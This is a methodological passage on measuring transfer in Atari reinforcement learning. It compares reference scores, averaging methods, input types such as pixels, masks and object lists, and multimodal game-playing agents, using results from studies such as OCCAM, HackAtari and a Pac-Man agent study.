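A specialised agent's score is the result of one algorithm, one training budget and one set of hyperparameters, so transferred policies can beat it, and sometimes do. Researchers still often call it an upper bound. Farebrother and colleagues do so for target-trained DQN, at least in theory, and *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) does so for agents trained on single Atari games, which it compares with one model trained on many.

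In the race-against-the-clock version of Breakout, Rusu and colleagues' default-trained agents outperformed the agents trained on that version. Rusu and colleagues note that shares can exceed 100% and that their specialised agents are generally not near-optimal. In Freeway with dense traffic, Farebrother and colleagues' regularised DQN agents scored 5.8 without practice on the target, while agents trained there for 50 million frames scored 4.8, which gives a share of 121%.

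Another result from the same study shows how low that reference was. Farebrother and colleagues trained the regularised agents for another 50 million frames on the dense-traffic version, and these agents scored 25.4. Agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames, the same total, scored only 7.5. An untrained agent seldom gets across dense traffic, so it receives few rewards to learn from, while an agent that already tends to walk up gets its first points quickly. The zero-shot score of 5.8 is 121% of the original reference but only 23% of 25.4.

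Training on a different version of a game can also help when the target version is noisy. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) programmed small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout and added random noise to the probabilities that govern what happens after each action. The noise lets the game jump to states it could not normally reach. They trained some agents on the noisy game and others on the game without noise, then tested both on the noisy one. In several of the 60 versions, the agents trained without noise scored higher. The same happened with some changes other than added noise, such as ghosts that teleport.

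Each result is an average over 500 agents, so luck in the training runs probably doesn't explain it. However, most of these agents stored a separate value for every state and action in a table, and they trained for only 1,000 episodes. Bono and colleagues also ran DQN as an extension, but they leave open whether their conclusions carry over to deep reinforcement learning.

Their explanation is that training without noise does no harm as long as both groups try much the same actions in the same states. On average, the two groups' exploration did differ more in the versions where training on the target gave higher scores. But they define the reward gap as the noise-free group's score minus the other group's, and report that it rises with the difference in exploration (a correlation of 0.43 in Pac-Man), which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Either the definition or the correlations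 may have the wrong sign.

A true ceiling would be the score of the best possible policy for the target. Pong has a known maximum of 21, but for most Atari games nobody knows what perfect play would score. The target-trained reference answers a narrower question, namely how the transferred policy compares with spending a stated budget on the target itself. The answer changes with the budget:

| Target | Share of reference after 50 million frames | After 100 million frames |
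|---|---|---|
| Freeway, varying speeds | 53% | 48% |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 34% | 26% |
| HERO, mode 1 | 6% | 2% |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 64% | 79% |

The share rises in Breakout because the reference score fell with further training, possibly by chance. For a fair comparison, the reference agent should use the same algorithm, network and number of frames as the source agent. If the simple policy or a transferred policy beats the reference agent, the experimenter should train the reference agent for longer or tune it better before dividing by its score.

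### Averaging over runs, versions and games

With several results, the experimenter can add up the scores first and then divide, or calculate a percentage for each result and average those:

ratio of means = Σ(S_i − T_i) / ΣS_i

mean of ratios = (1/n) × Σ[(S_i − T_i) / S_i]

The ratio of means is an average of the relative losses in which each result counts in proportion to its source score. Across games, this hands the result to whichever game awards the most points. Take three of IMPALA's results from Blüml and colleagues:

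| Game and change | Source | Target | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star Gunner, no mountains | 166,881 | 171,169 | −3% |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 6,244 | 0 | 100% |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 951 | 0 | 100% |

The performance loss is 2% when calculated as a ratio of means and 66% when calculated as a mean of ratios. The 2% figure is useless as a summary of transfer because IMPALA scored zero in two of the three games.

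Within one game, the mean of ratios is riskier than the ratio of means. Suppose three training runs score 100, 100 and 2 on the source and 50, 50 and 6 on the target. Their relative losses are 50%, 50% and −200%, which average to a gain of 33% only because one run never learned to play. The ratio of means is a loss of 48%. It is therefore sensible to average the runs of each game before dividing, and then average the percentages across games. To get an interval, the experimenter can resample the runs and repeat the whole calculation each time.

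The mean of ratios is also skewed across games, because a loss usually stops near 100% while a gain has no limit. In an extreme case, IMPALA's performance change in Asterix was +7,064%. Even if IMPALA had dropped to random play in the other 14 games of the human study, the average over all 15 would still be a gain of 378%. An interquartile mean would discard the Asterix result, but it can also discard complete failures. It is better to report a version with changed scoring on a separate line than to rely on a robust average to hide it.

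When a game has many versions, researchers have to decide whether each version counts as a separate result. HackAtari can give the paddle and the blocks in Breakout five colours each, and *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests agents on all 25 combinations. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses HackAtari versions of 13 games. If a study of 13 games averaged the results from those 25 versions of Breakout and one version of each other game, the Breakout colour changes would have 68% of the weight in the average.

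Blüml and colleagues avoid this by averaging the versions within each game first, so that each game counts once. For example, PPO kept 81%, 126%, 24% and 68% of its source score in four versions of Freeway, and none of it in the one version of Kangaroo. Pooling all five versions gives a loss of 40%, while averaging within each game first gives 63%.

Giving each game equal weight is a reasonable default, but results for versions of the same game can still differ widely. In Freeway, the 126% and 24% figures both come from stopping all the cars, in slightly different positions, and their average is close to neither. Where a game has both colour changes and changes in how objects move, separate averages for observation shifts and dynamics shifts are easier to interpret.

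### A minimum results table

Five scores per target are enough to calculate the absolute loss, the relative loss and the share of a target-trained reference, with or without a simple policy's score subtracted. Calculating a human-normalised loss also requires the human and random scores. A report should publish all the scores behind its losses, even if it highlights only one percentage. The table below gives the five scores for one target from each of the four games that Farebrother and colleagues studied, with standard deviations in parentheses.

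| Target version | Agent, source | Agent, target | Simple policy, source | Simple policy, target | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, varying speeds | 31.4 (0.2) | 15.8 (1.0) | 23.0 (1.4) | 7.5 (2.8) | 29.9 (0.7) |
| HERO, mode 1 | 9,034 (1,611) | 82 (89) | 150 (0) | 76 (8) | 1,425 (1,755) |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 72.5 (7.7) | 43.4 (11.1) | 2.3 (1.3) | 1.8 (1.1) | 67.6 (32.4) |
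| Space Invaders, moving shields | 699 (32) | 259 (88) | 244 (96) | 193 (66) | 754 (32) |

The caption should state the simple policy, the rule for choosing checkpoints, the number of training runs and test episodes, and the training budget on source and target. It should also mark any version that changes the scoring. Here the simple policy always takes the best single action. The agents are DQN agents from the last checkpoint of each of five runs, with 50 million frames of training and 100 test episodes per target.

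A column giving the loss of each training run, or the mean loss with an interval, would complete the table. The standard deviations of the source and target scores cannot replace this column because they leave out the covariance between the scores.

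## Comparing policies that receive different inputs

The same change to a game can affect two policies' inputs differently if they receive the game in different forms. When HackAtari paints the cars in Freeway black, the picture changes but the cars' positions do not. A policy that plays from images gets altered input, while a policy that plays from a list of positions gets the same numbers as before. If the second policy keeps its score, the test has not shown that it can handle new colours.

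### What each policy receives

Most Atari agents play from greyscale pixels, so a new colour reaches the policy only as a change in brightness. A masked-image policy receives similar frames after a program has removed everything except the objects. An object-list policy receives numbers that describe each object, such as its type and position, instead of an image. A policy can also play from the 128 bytes of memory where the Atari 2600 keeps the state of the game, or from text, such as a maze drawn with letters and symbols.

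Masks and object lists require an extractor, a program that finds the objects. Atari researchers often use OCAtari, which reads the objects' positions from the console's memory. HackAtari changes colours by overwriting other cells in that memory, so the object list stays the same. A policy that takes the memory values as input would receive the changed values.

The table shows what changes for each kind of input when the cars are painted black. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) report the scores in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, but they did not test memory values or text.

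| Input | What changes for the policy | Normal cars | Black cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Brightness of the cars | 32 | 23 |
| Object masks (objects as drawn, no background) | Brightness of the cars | 33 | 22 |
| Binary masks (a plain box for each object) | Nothing | 33 | 33 |
| Object list | Nothing | 30 | 30 |
| Memory values | Any colour values among the inputs | – | – |
| Text | Nothing, unless the text names colours | – | – |

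The two policies that received the new brightness lost about a third of their score, while the other two lost none of theirs. This robustness is useful to anyone who has a reliable extractor, but it comes from the extractor rather than from anything the policies learned.

### The OCCAM experiments

In the masking study, Blüml and colleagues tested a method called OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking). They trained PPO agents on 12 Atari games with six kinds of input: pixels, an object list and four kinds of mask. Besides object masks and binary masks, they used class masks, which fill each object's box with a shade that represents its type, and planes, which give each type of object its own black-and-white image. They trained every agent for 40 million frames, using three random seeds and the same published hyperparameters, then ran ten episodes per seed on each version of a game.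 The study therefore holds much more constant than most comparisons between inputs.

The scores below are interquartile means, on the normal game and then on the changed one.

| Game and change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| Boxing, red player and blue opponent | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
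| Amidar, enemies drawn as pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 526 → 108 | 199 → 322 |
| River Raid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 7,954 → 2,932 | 3,934 → 3,063 |
| Freeway, cars stopped at the edge | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 8 | 30 → 0 |
| Pong, still opponent | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 | 21 → 12 | 21 → −21 |

In Breakout and Boxing, the drop in score depends on how much of the colour change remains in the policy's input. Policies given pixels lost most of their score. Those given object masks, which keep the objects' appearance, lost less, and those given inputs without colour lost almost nothing.

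A change to the graphics can hurt a policy that receives object-based input even when it barely affects one that receives pixels. In Amidar, turning the enemy warriors into pigs doesn't change the rules, and the pixel policy scored about the same as before. But the score of the policy that receives planes fell by four fifths. This is probably because the extractor treats pigs as a different type of object, so the enemies disappeared from the plane where the policy had learned to expect them. Policies that receive binary masks, which show every type of object as the same kind of box, scored no lower than before.

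In River Raid, where a jet flies along a winding river, the masks remove the river. An agent can still learn the normal game because it can memorise where the banks are. When the edit straightened the river, agents using the three masked inputs in the table kept only 33% to 37% of their score, while agents using pixels kept 85%. This is a reason to check that a policy's input contains what a player would need in the target game before blaming the policy for a drop in score.

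The most surprising result is in Pong, where the policy that used the object list lost every point to the still opponent, even though the list contains the ball's exact position. The policy that used object masks lost only one point. Blüml and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks favour things that are close together in the image, such as a paddle and the ball that bounces off it. In a list, the opponent's position is just as easy to use as the ball's. They conclude that an agent can avoid the shortcut without a symbolic description of the game, and their results also show that having such a description is not enough to avoid it.

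The ranking of the masks is less certain. The OCCAM agents were trained with sticky actions but mainly tested without them, which leaves little randomness between episodes. With sticky actions on, agents using planes scored 17 against the still opponent and those using object masks scored 12, the reverse of the order in the table. Agents using pixels (−7) or the object list (−19) still lost. Masks therefore outperformed both of these inputs in Pong with or without sticky actions, but the best mask changed with the test conditions.

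Across the games, masks protected policies well against most visual edits but not against most changes to the rules. In Freeway with stopped cars, no policy kept more than a quarter of its score, whichever input it received.

### Object-based agents in the HackAtari study

The HackAtari study tested the masks and planes again and added two agents that play from object lists. One uses a neural network, and the other, SCoBots, turns the objects into readable concepts and chooses actions with a decision tree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports that SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in expert-human-normalised score of all the agents tested, at 20%. It is unclear from the wording whether this means a fifth of the source score or 20 points on the human scale.

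On nine of the 15 games in the human study, SCoBots lost less than 30%. The object-based agents all coped well with colour changes but had large losses on most gameplay changes. The scores below compare SCoBots with the study's pixel agent.

| Game and change | PPO from pixels | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red player | 99 → −1 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 21 → 21 |
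| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 30 → 41 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 335 → 266 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 720 → 108 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,620 → 90 |

An average of the losses hides how the agents differ in each game. Freeway is the strongest result for SCoBots. Both agents played the normal game about equally well, but only SCoBots took advantage of the stopped traffic. In Breakout, SCoBots lost nothing but had barely learned the game, scoring 21 points to the pixel agent's 391. In Space Invaders, the pixel agent lost 18% of its score and SCoBots lost 21%, but the pixel agent scored more than four times as many points in the target game.

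#### What else differed between the agents

The appendix of the HackAtari study lists several differences between these agents besides their input, although a caption describes input as the only difference. The agents with masks and planes trained for 40 million frames and the pixel agent for 200 million. SCoBots uses a decision tree, while the others use neural networks. The agent with an object list and a neural network receives two frames instead of four and has its own hyperparameters.

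The pixel agent's training length is unclear. The text gives 200 million frames, but the hyperparameter table gives 200 million timesteps, and one timestep normally covers four frames. The same row of the OCCAM study's table gives 10 million timesteps for 40 million frames. The pixel agent may have had either five or 20 times as much training as the masked agents. Twenty times is unlikely, because the pixel agent's reported training time was 4–6 hours, compared with 2–4 hours for most OCCAM agents on the same type of processor.

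The study also describes the pixel agent's network inconsistently. In the main text it is Nature-CNN, the small convolutional network introduced with DQN, but in the appendix it is a more complex IMPALA-style network. This matters because Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues themselves conclude that changing the architecture affects adaptation more than changing the algorithm. The layer shapes in a saved checkpoint would show which network was used.

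We can see how much such differences matter from the OCCAM study's own pixel agent, which used 40 million frames. All scores in the next table come from tests with sticky actions.

| Game and change | Pixels, 40 million frames | Pixels, 200 million frames | Planes, 40 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 148 → 36 | 391 → 4 | 371 → 390 |
| Pong, still opponent | 17 → −7 | 18 → −15 | 19 → 17 |
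| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 745 → 677 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 1,557 → 1,555 |
| Freeway, cars stopped at the edge | 31 → 8 | 31 → 39 | 33 → 22 |

In Freeway, planes transfer better than pixels if the pixel agent trained for 40 million frames, but worse if it trained for 200 million. In Breakout, the longer-trained pixel agent scored far more on the source game and less on the target, so using it makes the pixel agent's drop in score from source to target look larger. The two pixel agents may also have had different networks, so training length is not the only possible cause of these differences.

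The plane agents did better than both pixel agents in the other three games. In Breakout and Space Invaders, they reached about the same source score as the longer-trained pixel agent, so a low source score cannot explain their small losses. The case for planes in these games is fairly strong despite the mismatches in the original comparison.

### Object lists that lose more than pixels

*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, a newer comparison, found nearly the opposite for ordinary object lists. It trained pixel and object agents on 13 Atari games with PPO, giving each 40 million frames and five seeds. On HackAtari versions of ten games, the performance of pixel agents fell by 7%. For agents that received each object's position on the screen, it fell by 62% with a simple network and 30% with a transformer, which can compare the entries of a list with one another.

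Replacing screen positions with positions relative to the player's character cut these losses to 7% and 4%. If x is an object's position and a is the player's, the policy receives x − a. Moving the whole picture by d changes nothing, because

(x + d) − (a + d) = x − a

The paper reports a test of this in which the game was shifted within the frame. Scores fell by 88% with pixel input, by 44% to 50% with screen positions, and by 5% or less with relative positions. The policy with relative positions gets identical input before and after the shift, as the paper states, so any change in its score is noise. For that policy, the test confirms what the input leaves out, as the colour tests do, but doesn't measure what the policy learned.

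The HackAtari results are more informative because those edits do more than shift the picture. The form of the coordinates and the type of network changed the loss by more than the choice between pixels and objects did, so "object-based" is too broad a category to support a conclusion about transfer. But the source scores were not matched. On the human-normalised scale, the transformer reached 1.10 with relative positions and 0.54 with screen positions, while the pixel agent reached 0.69.

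### A matched comparison

To find out what an input contributes, the experimenter should hold the rest of the study constant. Every input can use the same algorithm, number of training frames and rule for choosing a checkpoint. The hyperparameters should be tuned separately for each input, with the same number of trials on the same validation variants. The OCCAM study used the same hyperparameters for the object list as for pixels. The object-list agent scored 49 in normal Breakout and the pixel agent scored 290, possibly because the settings didn't suit the object list.

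Training runs with the same number of frames can take different amounts of computing time. In the OCCAM study, one run took about 1 hour 40 minutes with the object list, 2–4 hours with pixels and 6–10 hours with planes. A user who pays for processor time could train the object-list agent on more frames at the same cost, so the report should state both frames and hours.

A policy that receives images and one that receives another kind of input cannot use identical networks, because a convolutional network expects an image. An experimenter can train two different networks for each input and check whether the same input gives better results with both. The inputs should also cover the same stretch of play, or at least the same number of frames.

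#### Including the extractor

An extractor that reads the game's memory makes no mistakes when the graphics change, but a user with only a camera or a screen can't use one. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* assumes perfect extraction and identifies detection quality as a topic to study. A realistic test would use a detector that finds objects in the image. The experimenter would train it only on source frames, freeze it along with the policy, and run both on the target game. If the detector misses the black cars, any resulting drop in score should count as part of the transfer loss.

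Results with exact positions are still useful alongside this, as an estimate of what the policy could do with a perfect detector. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games so that one program produces both the picture and the object list from the same game state. The list leaves out internal variables such as respawn counters, so the policy doesn't receive that hidden information. Researchers edit the program's source code instead of overwriting memory, which makes it easier to see which inputs an edit will affect. Because the games are new implementations, experimenters can't directly reuse agents trained on the original Atari versions and have to train every agent in JAXtari.

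#### Source scores and references

If one policy scores much higher than another on the source game, the drops in their scores on the target game are hard to compare. This wasn't a problem for Boxing and Pong in the OCCAM study, where all six inputs led to nearly the same source score. When source scores differ, the experimenter can plot each checkpoint's target score against its source score, with one curve per input. Readers can then compare target scores at the same source score wherever the curves cover the same range of source scores. If the ranges don't overlap, no formula can replace this comparison.

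Each type of input also needs its own reference agent, trained on the target game with that input. In River Raid, training masked agents on the straight river would show whether they can play it without an image of the banks. If they can, the large loss comes from having memorised the old river rather than from a lack of necessary information in the masked input.

### An invented example with two policies

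The following numbers are invented. One agent plays from pixels and the other from objects that a detector finds on the screen. Both use the same algorithm, number of training frames and tuning budget. When trained on the target game itself, the pixel agent gets a reference score of 110 and the object agent gets 90.

| Checkpoint and measure | Pixels | Objects | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint, source → target | 100 → 40 | 80 → 44 | Objects |
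| Last checkpoint, relative loss | 60% | 45% | Objects |
| Last checkpoint, share of reference | 36% | 49% | Objects |
| Target-selected checkpoint, source → target | 70 → 58 | 78 → 50 | Pixels |
| Target-selected checkpoint, relative loss | 17% | 36% | Pixels |
| Target-selected checkpoint, share of reference | 53% | 56% | Objects |

At the last checkpoint, the object policy beats the pixel policy on all three measures. If checkpoints are instead selected by their score on the target game, the pixel policy leads by eight points, because an earlier pixel checkpoint transferred much better than the final one. Dividing each score by that of a reference policy trained on the target game with the same type of input puts the object policy ahead again, 56% to 53%, although it still scores fewer points. The pixel reference scores higher than the object reference, so the same number of points is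 a smaller percentage of it.

Only the last-checkpoint rows are zero-shot results. For a user who must choose now and cannot play the target game, object inputs are the better choice, scoring 44 points to 40. The target-selected rows show that a better selection rule might reverse this, which is a reason to try a validation variant in the next study. The shares of the reference instead measure how much of the benefit of training on the target each policy gets without that training.

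The four-point lead could also be due to chance if there were too few training runs. If each agent had ten runs and target scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10, the difference would have a standard error of 4.5, which is too large to tell which input transfers better.

Suppose the experimenter also runs the same object policy with exact positions from memory, and it scores 82 on the source and 70 on the target. The loss of 36 points then splits into three parts:

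80 − 44 = (80 − 82) + (82 − 70) + (70 − 44) = −2 + 12 + 26

The policy accounts for 12 points of the loss. The detector accounts for the other 24, because it lowers performance by two points on the source and 26 on the target. A study that used only exact positions would have reported a loss of 12 points instead of 36.

### One model with text and images

Models that accept both text and images allow a closer comparison, because the same weights can play from either. *VisGym* (2026) rebuilt four visual puzzles, including a maze and a sliding-block puzzle, entirely from text characters. GPT-5 did better with text on most of them, often with three to four times its success rate with images. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with text on one puzzle, did worse on another and showed no significant difference on the other two.

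For puzzles in which the player corrects an equation made of matchsticks, all the models did much better with images than with text. The text version drew the digits with irregular characters that were probably hard to read. Text can therefore be the harder input, and a model can score poorly because the puzzle is badly rendered rather than because it reasons poorly.

Extra input can also lower a score. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B solved about 10% of grid puzzles from text, but only 2.8% when it also received images of the puzzles. The model still had all the information in the text, so the drop must come from how it handled text and images together. By contrast, *Gym-V* (2026) found that when written captions were added to images during training, agents learned Minesweeper and FrozenLake faster and finished with higher scores than with images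 alone.

These comparisons change the input but not the game, so they do not measure transfer between games. A transfer study could vary both by testing the same model on the source and target games, using text and images for each. If performance drops on the target game only with images, the model probably has trouble reading the changed picture. If it drops equally with both inputs, the model more likely has trouble choosing what to do.

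Perception scores may not predict how well an agent plays, which is a good reason to measure both abilities. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) had 13 models write programs to play games, and scored how well the programs extracted the game state and how well they played. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.34 and not statistically significant. The paper concludes that the two abilities are largely independent, but 13 models are too few to show this, because the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.75.

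### Perception, memory and decisions in Pac-Man

A score cannot show which part of an agent failed. To find the failing part of a Pac-Man agent, Wang, Wang and colleagues separated three steps in *Where It Breaks* (November 2026): reading the screen, keeping a map of the maze up to date, and choosing a move. The agent uses Qwen3.5-9B, a model that accepts text and images.

#### Decisions from text

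They first gave the model the maze as text, with summaries of the current state and its past moves, and trained it by reinforcement learning to choose directions. Text input removes errors in reading a picture. On eight mazes not used in training, the model cleared none of 96 games before training and 78 (81%) after. The 81% may be slightly high because the same 96 games helped to choose the checkpoint, although an earlier checkpoint had already cleared 77.

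The earlier checkpoint then played eight harder mazes, with 192 pellets to collect instead of 118, and cleared none of 96 games. A second checkpoint went from 61 clears to none. The policy received no images, so misreading them cannot have caused this failure. But the maze's size, its layout and the number of pellets all changed together, so the test does not show which change the policy could not handle.

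#### Reading the screen

For the next stage, Wang and colleagues trained the model to copy a screenshot into a full map, counting a copy as correct only if every cell matched. The model copied 256 of 531 maps correctly after training on one maze size, 401 after training on several sizes, and 427 (80%) after further training on how to answer. The final model also correctly copied 51 of 64 maps from an unseen family of layouts and 189 of 216 in unseen sizes. Its ability to read screenshots therefore transferred well, but copying accuracy does not measure whether its play would also transfer.

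#### The program around the model

In the visual version, a surrounding program, or harness, proposes routes, checks them for danger and carries out the one the model picks. The harness computes the routes from exact positions inside the game. Calling the agent a pixel policy would be misleading, because it depends on something close to an object list as well as on screenshots.

Better danger checks and a rule for following a chosen route to its end raised the number of cleared games from 40 to 62 out of 64, with no change to the model's weights. These games all used one map and allowed three extra lives. With no extra lives, the number rose from 7 to 27.

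With the better checks already in place and no extra lives, the route-following rule raised the trained model's clears from 18 to 27 but changed the untrained model's from 11 to 9. Comparing two models inside one harness may therefore measure which model the harness suits. If the harness also differs between source and target, its effect becomes part of the transfer loss.

#### Memory and missing information

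A later version builds its map from screenshots and the visible results of its moves. In one recorded case, it misread Pac-Man's position by one cell. The program assumes that Pac-Man can only stand on floor, so it replaced a wall in its map with floor. The next reading of Pac-Man's position was correct, but the wall stayed missing. Accuracy on single frames can therefore overstate how well an agent knows the maze, since a brief error can affect every later route, though one case cannot show how often this happens. Wang and colleagues suggest storing walls separately from moving characters, so that an error about one cannot overwrite the other.

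Correct positions were also not enough without the ghosts' headings. In 431 recorded states from four games, the agent had the right positions for Pac-Man and the pellets, but in 291 of them it lacked the heading of at least one ghost. The danger check rejected every move it tested in 292 states. When the researchers supplied the true headings for the ghosts they could match, that number fell to 92. Supplying more exact positions left the number at 292.

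Replacing one part of the input with its true value in this way shows which information a decision depends on, and an experimenter could do the same on a source and a target game. The replacements here affected single decisions in recorded states, many of which came from the same game. To find out how many more games the agent would clear with the correct headings, the agent would have to play new games from start to finish.
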